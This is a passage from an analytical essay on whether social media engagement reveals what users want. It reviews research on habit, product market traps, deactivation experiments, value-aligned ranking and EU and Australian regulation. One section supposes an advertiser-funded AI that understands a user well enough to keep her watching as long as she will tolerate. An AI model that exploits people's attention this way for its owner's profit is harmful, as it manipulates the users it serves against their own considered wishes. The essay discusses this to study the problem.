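Many behavioural economists settle such conflicts by asking what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists assume that the inner agent exists and reasons correctly, but they offer no account of its psychology.

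One of their examples is an experiment in which workers chose a free snack to eat a week later. People who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than people who chose just after lunch. The time of day when they chose is no reason to eat differently the following week, so there is something inconsistent about these choices. But it doesn't follow that people truly prefer the healthy snack and choose the unhealthy one by mistake, because a perfectly rational person could like either.

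Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying a higher tariff for identical electricity. The lower price makes one tariff objectively better, but no comparable standard ranks canals above car parks. They also point out that the word "mistake" is convenient, because it lets a planner overrule an adult's choice while claiming to carry out the adult's own wishes. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate, by contrast, openly overrules a real desire. A company that corrected the "mistakes" of a billion users would be doing what the planner does.

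*The econ within or the econ above* offers defenders of purified preferences a reply, proposing that the idea does not need an inner agent if it relies on "structural" rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. People also sometimes act against their own habits, and an outsider can observe this without imagining a better self. In the Netflix debate, another participant described trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the participant wanted. Anyone who takes revealed preference seriously should count that attempt, since it is also behaviour.

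The objection also applies to clicks as much as to purified preferences, because if people have no inner agent with settled preferences, clicks can't reveal such preferences. Infante and colleagues discuss a cafeteria example, made famous by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, in which customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. The director can't just give people what they would have chosen anyway, because what they choose depends on how the director lays out the food. The same is true of a feed, where something has to go at the top and will get more clicks for being there.

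Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a review of Sugden's later book, that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which judges arrangements by whether people could agree to them. Sugden doesn't conclude that clicks measure welfare. For feeds, his approach would shift attention from what Joan really wants to what terms she would accept.

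### Habit or addiction

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who study habits, think "addiction" is usually the wrong word for people's use of feeds, though many users and the families now suing the platforms describe it that way. If users are addicted, their heavy use is weak evidence of what they want. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) reports that in Anderson and Wood's survey of 380 American adults who use Instagram, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they felt addicted, but only about 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction on a scale based on clinical criteria.

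In a second study, of 824 people, Anderson and Wood had some participants read a warning from the US Surgeon General that heavy social media use is addictive, and then reflect on their own "addictive" use. These participants felt less in control, blamed both themselves and the app more, and recalled more failed attempts to cut back than people who answered the same questions without this introduction. Some complaints about being hooked may therefore come from what people have read about addiction, which is a reason to be careful about using complaints as evidence.

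The 2% figure comes from participants whose average age was 44, and Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) quotes a psychologist who wants the study repeated with adolescents and young adults. The scale may also miss people who have come to see constant phone-checking as normal and so don't recognise it as an impairment, according to a reply quoted in The Independent.

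Laboratory evidence also counts against the idea that TikTok is addictive. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, had 95 people decide how much effort to exert to earn time on TikTok or Netflix. Addictive drugs are thought to make people want the drug more than they enjoy it, so if TikTok were addictive, people should have been unusually willing to work for it. They were about as willing to work for TikTok as for Netflix, although the evidence for no difference is weak. In a second experiment, the researchers found no sign that people who called themselves addicted to TikTok were more willing to work for it than people who didn't.

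None of this shows that use reveals preference. Gunschera and colleagues found that participants enjoyed TikTok less than Netflix, even though they were about as willing to work for it. A platform that measured only effort would have rated the two about equally. Anderson and Wood define a habit as something a person does automatically in a familiar setting. They say that social media habits can drift away from people's original reasons for use or conflict with their other goals, and they recommend ways to realign use with current preferences. Calling Joan's evening viewing a habit removes the suggestion that she is ill, but it leaves open whether she wants twelve clips. It also suggests that at least some of them played because it was nine o'clock and she was on the sofa.

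### If the defenders are right

The defence of revealed preference is most convincing for slow, costly choices with visible consequences, like buying a sofa or renewing a subscription, and least convincing for watching the next clip in a feed. It could still hold for feeds if people would keep the feed as a whole when offered a real alternative. In that case, experiments should show that people who get the feed they asked for drift back to the old one, and that people who give up a feed for a month are no better off.

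If those predictions hold, feeds give little warning about preference-satisfying AI, because feeds themselves do little harm. The greater danger would be an AI that overruled people's choices in favor of what its designers imagined their better selves would want. But finding that feeds do little harm would be only slight reassurance about the AI in the earlier thought experiment, under which people's wants stop developing. Anyone who judges outcomes only by people's choices has to count that world as a success, whatever feeds turn out to do.

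## The view that the business model is at fault

Suppose the company behind Joan's video app knew that she would rather have stopped after three clips of shouting drivers and gone to bed, and that a whole Sunday of reflection wouldn't change her mind. The company makes its money by showing advertisements between clips, so if Joan stopped at three, it would lose whatever it earns from the other nine. It would have a financial reason to ignore her preferences even if it knew them perfectly.

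On this view, feeds do roughly what their owners want. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes social media as a market with users on one side and advertisers on the other. Most users pay nothing. Advertisers pay for users' attention, and an ad can run during time a user regrets as easily as during time she is glad she spent.

### What a company would do with better information

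Adding advertising to the potato-chip model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows how this view differs from the idea that feeds misread their users. In the earlier example, making content more moreish lengthened a visit from 10 items to 15 but cut the user's net welfare from 5 to zero, and any further increase in moreishness would have driven the user away. If each item earns one cent from advertising, the company makes 15 cents from the longer visit and 10 from the shorter one.

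A well-meaning platform could reach that point by accident, but a company that knew everything about the user would go there deliberately and stop just short of driving the user away. Its better information would keep it from losing a customer but would not benefit the user.

A fully informed company that charged for visits would instead remove the moreishness and bring the value of a visit back up to 5, because it can't charge more than a visit is worth to the user. It might then take much of that value as its fee, but the value would exist. This only works if users know how their visits go. People who underestimate how much they will watch may keep paying for visits that do them no good.

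The two views therefore disagree about platforms that differ from Facebook or TikTok in one respect at a time:

| Who pays, and what the platform learns from | If feeds misread users | If the business model is at fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisers pay; the platform learns from behaviour | Much regret | Much regret |
| Nobody advertises; the platform learns from behaviour | Much regret | Little regret |
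| Advertisers pay; the platform knows what users would endorse | Little regret | Much regret |

Today's big feeds are all in the first row, where the two views make the same prediction. Examples of the second row are easier to look for than examples of the third, but real ones tend to differ from the big feeds in too many other ways. Mastodon is a nonprofit social network that, according to Bursztyn and colleagues, lets users tune its recommendation algorithms. If its users regretted their time there less, either view could explain it, because Mastodon removes the profit motive and also lets users correct the algorithm's guesses. Netflix has traditionally relied on subscriptions, and the people in Gunschera and colleagues' experiment enjoyed it more than TikTok, but a drama series and a stream of short clips would differ even if both were funded the same way.

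Both explanations can be true. In some models, users suffer large losses even without any bad incentives, so removing advertising might fix only part of the problem. A company that profits from time that users regret spending also has little reason to measure it.

### Misaligned with whom?

In September 2025, researchers from the University of Michigan, Stanford and MIT reported that X's feed did not match its users' values. It favoured posts that rated highly for stimulation and hedonism over posts about caring and universal concern. A participant in an online forum discussion of the finding asked whether such a feed is really "misaligned", the usual word in AI research for a system that pursues the wrong goals. The participant suggested that it might be aligned with its company's motives, such as profit, and that nobody should have expected anything else.

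The choice of word affects what would count as a fix. If X's engineers wanted the feed to reflect users' values and failed, then better methods for giving a machine the right goal would help. If the feed already has the goal its owner wants, those methods would make it better at pursuing that goal. We can't tell from the finding about values which is true. A charity that ranked posts by clicks could also end up with too much hedonism, because hedonistic posts are easy to react to quickly.

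### Why people don't simply leave

The main objection to blaming advertising is that platforms also lose advertising revenue when users quit, so a company planning for the long term should want its users to be glad they used its platform. Companies do sometimes accept short-term losses, as YouTube did when it began optimizing for watch time.

The threat of quitting protects users only a little, because a feed only has to be slightly better than whatever else the user could be doing. A company can also keep people by making the alternative worse. Suppose the value of the outside option in the potato-chip model drops from 1 to 0.9 because evenings without the app have become lonelier. The company can now stretch visits from 15 items to almost 17 before the user quits. The user is then worse off by about 1.7 than on an evening before the app existed, but still has no reason to leave.

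Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap when people feel pressure to use a product because others use it, although they would prefer that it didn't exist. They looked for such a trap in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, first published as *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025).

The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers would later pick an amount at random, and would offer it only if a student's earlier answers suggested they would accept. This gives people a reason to answer truthfully. A student who would leave for $50 but asks for $70 will miss out if the random amount is $60, and asking for more can't raise the offer.

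The students answered this question under three conditions. In the first, everyone else kept using the platform. In the second, the researchers were also asking the other participants at the university to deactivate, and some would presumably agree. In the third, all participants at the university would deactivate together, and students could either ask for payment or offer to pay for this to happen.

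| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the student leaves | Asks for $55 | Asks for $47 |
| Some others probably leave too | Asks for $39 | Asks for $37 |
| Everyone leaves (average among users) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves (average including non-users) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The averages in the first row suggest that users value the platforms highly, and about 90% of users put a positive value on access. That share fell to about 70% in the second condition. When the choice was between everyone having the platform and nobody having it, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users gave the platform a negative value. Most non-users were also willing to pay for a shutdown (83% for TikTok and 56% for Instagram), although they could already avoid using the apps themselves.

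The first and third rows together show roughly how unpleasant it is to be left out. An average TikTok user would pay $24 for nobody on campus to have TikTok, but would need to be paid $55 to be the only one who leaves. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore about $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. Using the app makes up $55 of that loss, so the student uses it and remains $24 worse off than if nobody had it.

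The researchers also asked users who wished a platform didn't exist why they kept using it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these users for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. For comparison, the study included Maps, an app with no social side. Only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without Maps, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

### What use reveals in a trap

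These results are a problem for anyone who infers preferences from use, even when users aren't impulsive. A student in the trap might have perfect self-control and stand by the decision to use Instagram after a month of reflection. That decision correctly shows that the student prefers using Instagram *given that everyone else does*, but not that the student is better off because Instagram exists. Consumer surplus, as economists normally measure it, has the same limitation, because it takes everyone else's use as given and so captures only the first row of the table.

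Offering each student a better app, or a better way to quit, won't necessarily help either, because every student can choose well and the group can still end up in a situation that many of its members would pay to get out of.

The size of the effect is less certain than the dollar figures suggest. Although 60% of TikTok users gave the platform a negative value in the third condition, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46% gave a negative value, but 57% said they would prefer a world without it. Some students might have liked the idea of a campus-wide month off TikTok without wanting to abolish it. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the two measures are highly correlated across individuals, which is better evidence of who dislikes the platforms more than of how many people are trapped.

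They also acknowledge that college students aren't typical users. Students live close together and much of their social life depends on knowing what everyone else knows, so fear of missing out is probably stronger among them than among their parents. (Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organizes collective breaks from social media, so they have a stake in the idea.)

The experiment is better evidence about quitting than about advertising. A nonprofit Instagram with a reverse-chronological feed could create the same trap if everyone on campus used it. The profit motive adds a reason to deepen the trap. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand by making life without its product worse. Their examples are TikTok hiding comments on videos, and X hiding full threads, from people without accounts. They also suggest that companies may design notifications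 to increase the fear of missing out, but the experiment didn't test this. The safest conclusion is that the threat of losing users constrains a social platform less than the threat of losing customers constrains a furniture seller.

### Courts and regulators

ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing harm to a user. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley, or KGM, said that she had been hooked on social media since childhood and that this had worsened her psychological problems. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

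American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they said could make people use the platforms longer and less intentionally. In June the judge denied the companies' requests for a new trial, and both appealed in July. The case could influence thousands of similar lawsuits.

The verdict counts against the view that feeds harm nobody, but it doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A company could be negligent because it profited from compulsive use and ignored the harm, or because it believed that a child who watched for hours was enjoying it.

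The European Commission has challenged the same features under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms, and in February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, which could push people into "autopilot mode". The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

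In July, the Commission announced a similar finding against Meta, also covering autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission thinks Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". The same post calls the legal basis contestable. PPC Land (2026) notes that Meta can defend itself before the Commission makes any final decision or imposes a fine.

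A third preliminary finding, in November, concerned "rabbit holes" in TikTok's main feed. *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of someone who presses "not interested" under a weight-loss video and may still get more videos on the subject. TikTok rejected these findings too, as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). If the Commission is right, TikTok can't explain this by saying that it only has clicks to learn from, because the user has given it explicit feedback. But the cause might still be a misunderstanding, if the system applies the feedback to one video and the user means the whole topic.

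All of these measures would change the design of feeds but leave the advertising in place. That could be enough if the main problem is that feeds infer people's preferences wrongly. But if the business model is at fault, companies that have to switch off infinite scroll will still profit from long sessions and will look for other ways to get them.

In September 2026, Australia's government proposed requiring platforms to notify new and existing users and ask what they want in their default feed. Users could opt in to personalized recommendations, or opt out and see the friends and creators they follow (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred a rule that the algorithmic feed not be the default.

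Parliament passed the wider bill, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November. Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026) confirms that the law will let users opt out of algorithmic feeds. The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million, but it needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and their amendments raised the maximum to 5% of a company's global revenue. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the US ambassador and the Australian opposition warned of censorship, and that the opposition leader promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

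The opt-out could provide useful evidence, though people will argue about what it means. If few Australians use it, defenders of revealed preference will say that people like their feeds. Others will answer that the companies designed the notification and had an incentive to make the other option look dull. The opt-out also won't free anyone from a trap like the one Bursztyn and colleagues describe, because each person chooses alone.

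### The same machine with a different master

If the business model is the main problem, how a powerful AI treats people's wants will depend on whom it serves. An AI that understood Joan completely and worked for an advertiser-funded company could find the exact number of clips she would tolerate. An AI with the same understanding that worked for Joan could show her three clips and then suggest that she go to bed. Better understanding of what people really want would make the first AI more profitable and the second kinder. Feeds would then be a warning about an AI whose owner earns money from people's attention, but little evidence about one whose builders simply want to satisfy people (though companies that sell chat assistants face commercial pressures of their own).

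Another participant in the 2025 forum discussion extended the argument to capitalism as a whole. Even market enthusiasts don't usually think capitalism is aligned with human values in general, the participant argued, so we may already live with a misaligned superhuman optimizer. But capitalism still depends on human workers, and companies have to pay them. If AI did most of the work, there might be no market for human labour and no commercial reason to keep people fed. The participant added that this doesn't mean any other economic system would serve people better.

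The students' answers complicate the idea that an AI would be safe as long as it worked for its user. If every TikTok user on campus had a perfectly loyal assistant, nearly every assistant would advise its user to stay on TikTok, because quitting while everyone else stays is worse for that user than staying. The assistants could get these users the campus-wide break that 60% of them would pay for only by serving them as a group, which includes people who like TikTok and would vote to keep it.

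## How large the gap is between what people use and what they endorse

Joan might complain that the app showed her shouting drivers when she wanted canals, or that she enjoyed the drivers but was still watching them at half past eleven. The first complaint is about which items a feed picks, and the second is about how much time people spend on it. A feed could do well on one and badly on the other, so researchers need to measure the two gaps separately. Nobody can observe reflective preferences, so researchers compare what people get from feeds with what they say they want, plan in advance or will pay for.

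### Which posts people see

Milli and colleagues measured the first gap on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets in their engagement-based feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, then asked the users about all of these tweets in random order. More than half of the users took part more than once, so the study collected 1,730 pairs of feeds.

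For each tweet, users said how they thought the author felt and how the tweet made them feel. If the tweet was political, they also said whether the author was attacking the other side. They were then asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, and could answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

| | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
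| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Readers want tweets like this | +0.06 SD |
| Readers want tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The unit is the standard deviation (SD) of users' average answers for their chronological feeds, and by convention 0.2 SD is a small effect. If those averages follow a bell curve, a typical engagement feed ranked above about 68% of chronological feeds for anger, but above only about 52% for how much users wanted its tweets.

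Overall, then, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than a plain list of recent posts. This supports the defenders of revealed preference, though only weakly. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, yet users rated its tweets barely higher. (On average, the two feeds had 2.35 of their ten tweets in common, which hides some of the difference. Without the shared tweets it would be nearer 0.08 SD.)

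The findings on political tweets weaken the defenders' case. Although the algorithm could learn from each user's past behaviour, it picked political tweets that users wanted less than those they would have seen in a chronological feed. This fits the view that feeds infer users' preferences wrongly, because people react to angry political tweets they would rather not see. But it also fits the view that the business model is at fault, since Twitter could sell advertising around those tweets whether or not users wanted them.

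One way to tell these two views apart is to remove hostile posts and see whether the company loses anything. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment that changed how much partisan hostility people saw in their feeds on X. People who saw less of it felt less angry while using the feed, by about 5 points on the study's scale, and people who saw more felt angrier by about the same amount. Neither change had a measurable effect on how often people opened the site or how many posts they liked.

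If hostile posts don't increase engagement, greed is a poor explanation for why X shows them. However, people who saw less hostility averaged 1.49 sessions a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group. The experiment was too small to distinguish this 2.6% drop from chance, but a company would certainly care about a drop of that size. The improved Netflix recommender that Aridor and colleagues studied raised viewing by only 0.37%. The hostility experiment is therefore only weak evidence for misreading rather than greed.

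### Feeds that people would choose

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed for each user. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They took the ten highest-scoring tweets from the 18 or so that the user had rated, breaking ties at random. Tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and political hostility than those in the engagement feed.

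But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about the same. Agan and colleagues found more racial favouritism in Facebook's feed than users said they wanted. Political favouritism may be more deliberate, in which case a feed that follows people's considered wishes will contain more of it.

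The side effect might not appear on a real platform. Users may be happy to read civil tweets from the other party, but the pool probably contained few of them, since the engagement algorithm had picked about half the pool. The score also had only three possible values, which produced many ties. When Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal and users did not see more tweets from their own side.

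Kim and colleagues asked young American adults to arrange 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented person. Their feeds had about as much political variety as a feed that ranked the same posts by total engagement, with more trustworthy sources near the top. They resembled the engagement feed less than random shuffles of the posts did. But the researchers had deliberately chosen posts with a range of political views, and people may be more broad-minded when designing a feed for a stranger than when choosing what to read themselves.

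Kim and colleagues' study can't show how common the gap is, because they interviewed only 20 people and excluded anyone without a gap. Their screening survey doesn't show it either. It gave people one minute to react on instinct to eight posts, then asked them to divide ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The survey counted someone as having a gap if they reacted to low-quality news but gave that category no more than one coin. Only four otherwise eligible people had no gap by this measure, but anyone who spread the coins evenly would have given most posts just one, so a single careless like could be enough to count as a gap.

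The interviews are more useful as evidence of how people think about the problem. Two of the 20 participants deliberately built an engagement feed because they imagined themselves working for a social media company. Two others wanted an educational feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. So even a feed built from considered choices can be poor if people don't know enough about the items they're choosing.

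### What people value and what they reply to

Another approach is to ask people what they value in life and check whether their feeds reflect those values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026, first released in September 2025), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model labelled the values in each post, and the researchers reordered each person's X feed to favour the values that person had chosen.

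Across 188 feeds, the new order had almost nothing in common with X's. The two rankings put a random pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time. An alphabetical ranking would match the new order about 50% of the time, so the low match doesn't mean X's ranking went against users' values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell which of two unlabelled feeds reflected their values, though this became harder as they combined more values. Recognising a feed is different from wanting to use it, so these results are better evidence that an alternative is possible than that people would prefer it.

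Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, tested whether the algorithm conflicts with users' values. They collected feeds from 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and compared each user's ranking of the 19 values with how often each value appeared in posts from accounts the user followed. The average correlation was 0.30, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse, so people had evidently chosen to follow accounts that shared their values. But among these accounts' posts, the correlation between users' values and what the algorithm favoured was −0.15.

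So the algorithm starts with posts that suit the user fairly well and tilts the selection away from the user's values. The tilt was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Users didn't seem to notice how large the tilt was, since both groups thought the algorithm leaned towards their values.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. Users mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies showed almost no such match, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly the other way, because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of users' likes, reposts and replies, but the 2023 weights counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. If all the other actions had been likes, replies would have had about two-thirds of the total weight. Under X's August 2026 weights,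 which count a reply ten times as much as a like, their share would be about 42%.

This is good evidence for misreading because it identifies a specific signal that X might be misinterpreting. It isn't proof, because the researchers had only 961 labelled actions from 149 people and didn't test the effect of changing the weight on replies. A person's values are also an imperfect guide to what they want to read. Joan might rank caring as her top value but not want to see posts about it after a day of caring for patients.

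Both the 2023 audit and the 2024 data describe older versions of the feed. X has since moved to the system whose code it published in 2026, which gives "not interested" a large negative weight. That change might have narrowed the gap, but we can't determine this from the older data.

### How much time people would take back

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured the second gap. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up an average of 153 minutes a day. (Most people wouldn't call browsing the web "social media", but the study's main result includes it.)

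The researchers randomly chose a quarter of participants to receive a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most versions of the tool either made people wait for extra time or didn't allow it.

People with the bonus used the apps for 56 minutes less a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used them for 19 minutes less a day over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less a day over the three weeks after that. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks.

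From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use. They reasoned as follows:

1. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced it by about 24 minutes. If people respond to prices in a straight line, a charge of $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect as the limits.
2. The researchers took $1.09 an hour as the strength of temptation, assuming that the limits removed all of it.
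3. The way the bonus's effect faded shows how strongly use builds habits. An extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to about a third of a minute more in the next. If the extra use continues indefinitely, habit roughly doubles it, so temptation ends up adding 48 minutes a day instead of 24. That is 31% of 153.

The experiment therefore measured a reduction of about 16%, and the rest of the 31% estimate comes from the model. The researchers point out that one result counts against the model. If old habits were fading, the effect of the limits should have grown over time, but it shrank slightly. However, most of their alternative assumptions gave estimates above 31%. It seems reasonable to conclude that these people would have taken back between a sixth and a third of the time they spent on the apps, though about half of the time the limits saved went to other apps on the same phone.

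Individuals vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs each person only about 22 cents a day, because people value the extra time on their phones only slightly less than what they would do instead. That adds up to about $20 billion a year across American users, according to the 2026 brief. The brief also cites estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its users, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off for having it.

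These results are a problem for the claim that time spent shows what people want, because setting a limit, or giving up money to keep one, is also a choice. Only 5% of people in the original sample already used an app to limit their phone use, which a defender of revealed preference could cite as evidence that few people want limits. But the experimenters walked participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal, while ordinary tools are often buried in settings menus and most are easy to override. Even Apple's tool is easy to override, and Apple mainly sells phones, so advertising can't be the whole reason.

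The experiment provides less evidence about whether the cause is platforms misreading what users want or their business model. A well-meaning platform that measured only time would count the extra 48 minutes as a success, but so would one that cared only about selling advertising. The figures are also from early in the pandemic, before short videos took over so many feeds, and cover only adults.

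### What happens when people leave

In several other experiments, researchers paid people to deactivate their accounts. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. In that experiment, 580 people deactivated and 1,081 served as controls, according to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), a study of self-control tools. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends.

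*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (working paper 2025, journal version 2026) reports results from a larger project conducted before the 2020 election. One group of users deactivated their accounts for six weeks, while the control group did so for only the first week.

| Experiment | Change in use | Effect on well-being |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, 2018 | Four weeks off | +0.09 SD |
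| Facebook, 2020 | Six weeks off instead of one | +0.060 SD |
| Instagram, 2020 | Six weeks off instead of one | +0.041 SD |
| Bonus for using six apps less, 2020 | 56 minutes less a day | +0.09 SD |
| Time limits on six apps, 2020 | 22 minutes less a day | +0.04 SD (could be chance) |

The measures differ a little. The 2020 deactivation study combined happiness, depression and anxiety, while the gain from the bonus came mainly from better concentration, with no clear change in happiness. All the effects are small. An improvement of 0.09 SD would move the median person to about the 54th percentile. According to the 2026 brief, that is roughly 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy.

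People who gave up a feed for a month were slightly better off, and those who left Facebook in 2018 used it much less after they were free to return. This is mild evidence against the defenders' view that people's choices are the better guide, which predicts that they would be no better off. The small size of the gain also contradicts the idea that feeds make most of their users miserable. The effects may be larger in some groups. An exploratory analysis suggests that women under 25 account for the Instagram result and people over 35 for the Facebook one.

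Feeds could still be much worse than they need to be, even if deactivation has only a small effect. In the potato-chip model, a platform can, by accident or for profit, deprive users of nearly all the benefit a better feed would give them before they quit. Deactivation studies compare the existing feed with no feed, so they can't detect that loss. They also leave everyone else on the platform, so they don't measure any benefit from a whole group leaving together. Many of the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study were willing to pay for their group to leave.

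### Telling the explanations apart

Allcott and colleagues have collected data that could help separate temptation from real wants. When people in their experiment reached a time limit, some could extend it immediately, while others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes or couldn't extend it at all. If people who must wait 20 minutes ask for about as much extra time as people who can have it immediately, they probably do want it, and the defenders are right about those minutes. If requests fall sharply with even a short delay, most of the extra use was impulse. The 2026 brief lists this analysis as forthcoming. The test is imperfect because someone who has to wait may find something else to do.

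To tell whether the gap comes from misreading users' preferences or from bad incentives, a platform funded by advertising would have to offer some users a feed they endorse and measure the effect on revenue. It could randomly give half of its users the current feed and the other half one trained on what people say after looking back over a week of viewing. A year later, it would compare revenue from the two groups, ask everyone whether they were glad of the time they had spent, and let them try both feeds before choosing one to keep.

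If people were happier with the new feed and revenue held up, the company had been misreading its users and would have good reason to switch. If people were happier but revenue fell, the business model would be the obstacle. If most people tried both and calmly chose the old feed, their clicks had been a good guide to what they wanted. The experiment would need to run for a long time, because users who are close to quitting look like the most satisfied users until they leave. A short test could also make a temporary loss look permanent.

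## Whether asking people gives a better target than watching them

To offer people a feed they endorse, a platform would first have to find out what they endorse. It can't observe this directly, but it can look for signals that reflect it better than clicks and watch time do. Some require no extra effort from users, such as whether they come back the next day. Others require more, from a second to press a "see less" button to many minutes to describe an ideal feed.

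*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects what seven large platforms had learned about these alternatives. It draws on a one-day workshop with platform staff and academics, and on published and leaked documents.

### Whether people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose working out what content is worth to people from the timing of their visits. They assume that a worthwhile visit makes someone more likely to return for a long time, while a merely moreish one leads to a burst of visits that soon dies away. In their model, each visit temporarily raises the rate at which the user comes back. After t days, the increase is:

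a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

Here a₁ is the average number of extra visits that come from the session's appeal to system 1, and a₂ is the average number that come from its value to system 2. The b terms are the rates at which the two effects fade, and b₁ is larger. Suppose b₁ is 2 per day and b₂ is 0.1 per day. About 86% of the extra visits due to impulse then happen within a day, while half of those due to value happen after the first week. The platform can therefore use the timing of visits to distinguish two sessions that bring a user back equally often. It estimates an impulsive taste and a considered taste for each user, and ranks posts only by the considered one.

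Agarwal and colleagues prove that this separation is possible if visits follow the model, and their method worked well on simulated data. They haven't shown that real visits follow the model. They also leave out long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may have little to do with how good the last one was. The same difficulty arises with someone who opens Instagram every evening at nine out of habit, or a student who returns because everyone else on campus is there. Both will keep coming back for months, and the model will attribute their visits to the content.

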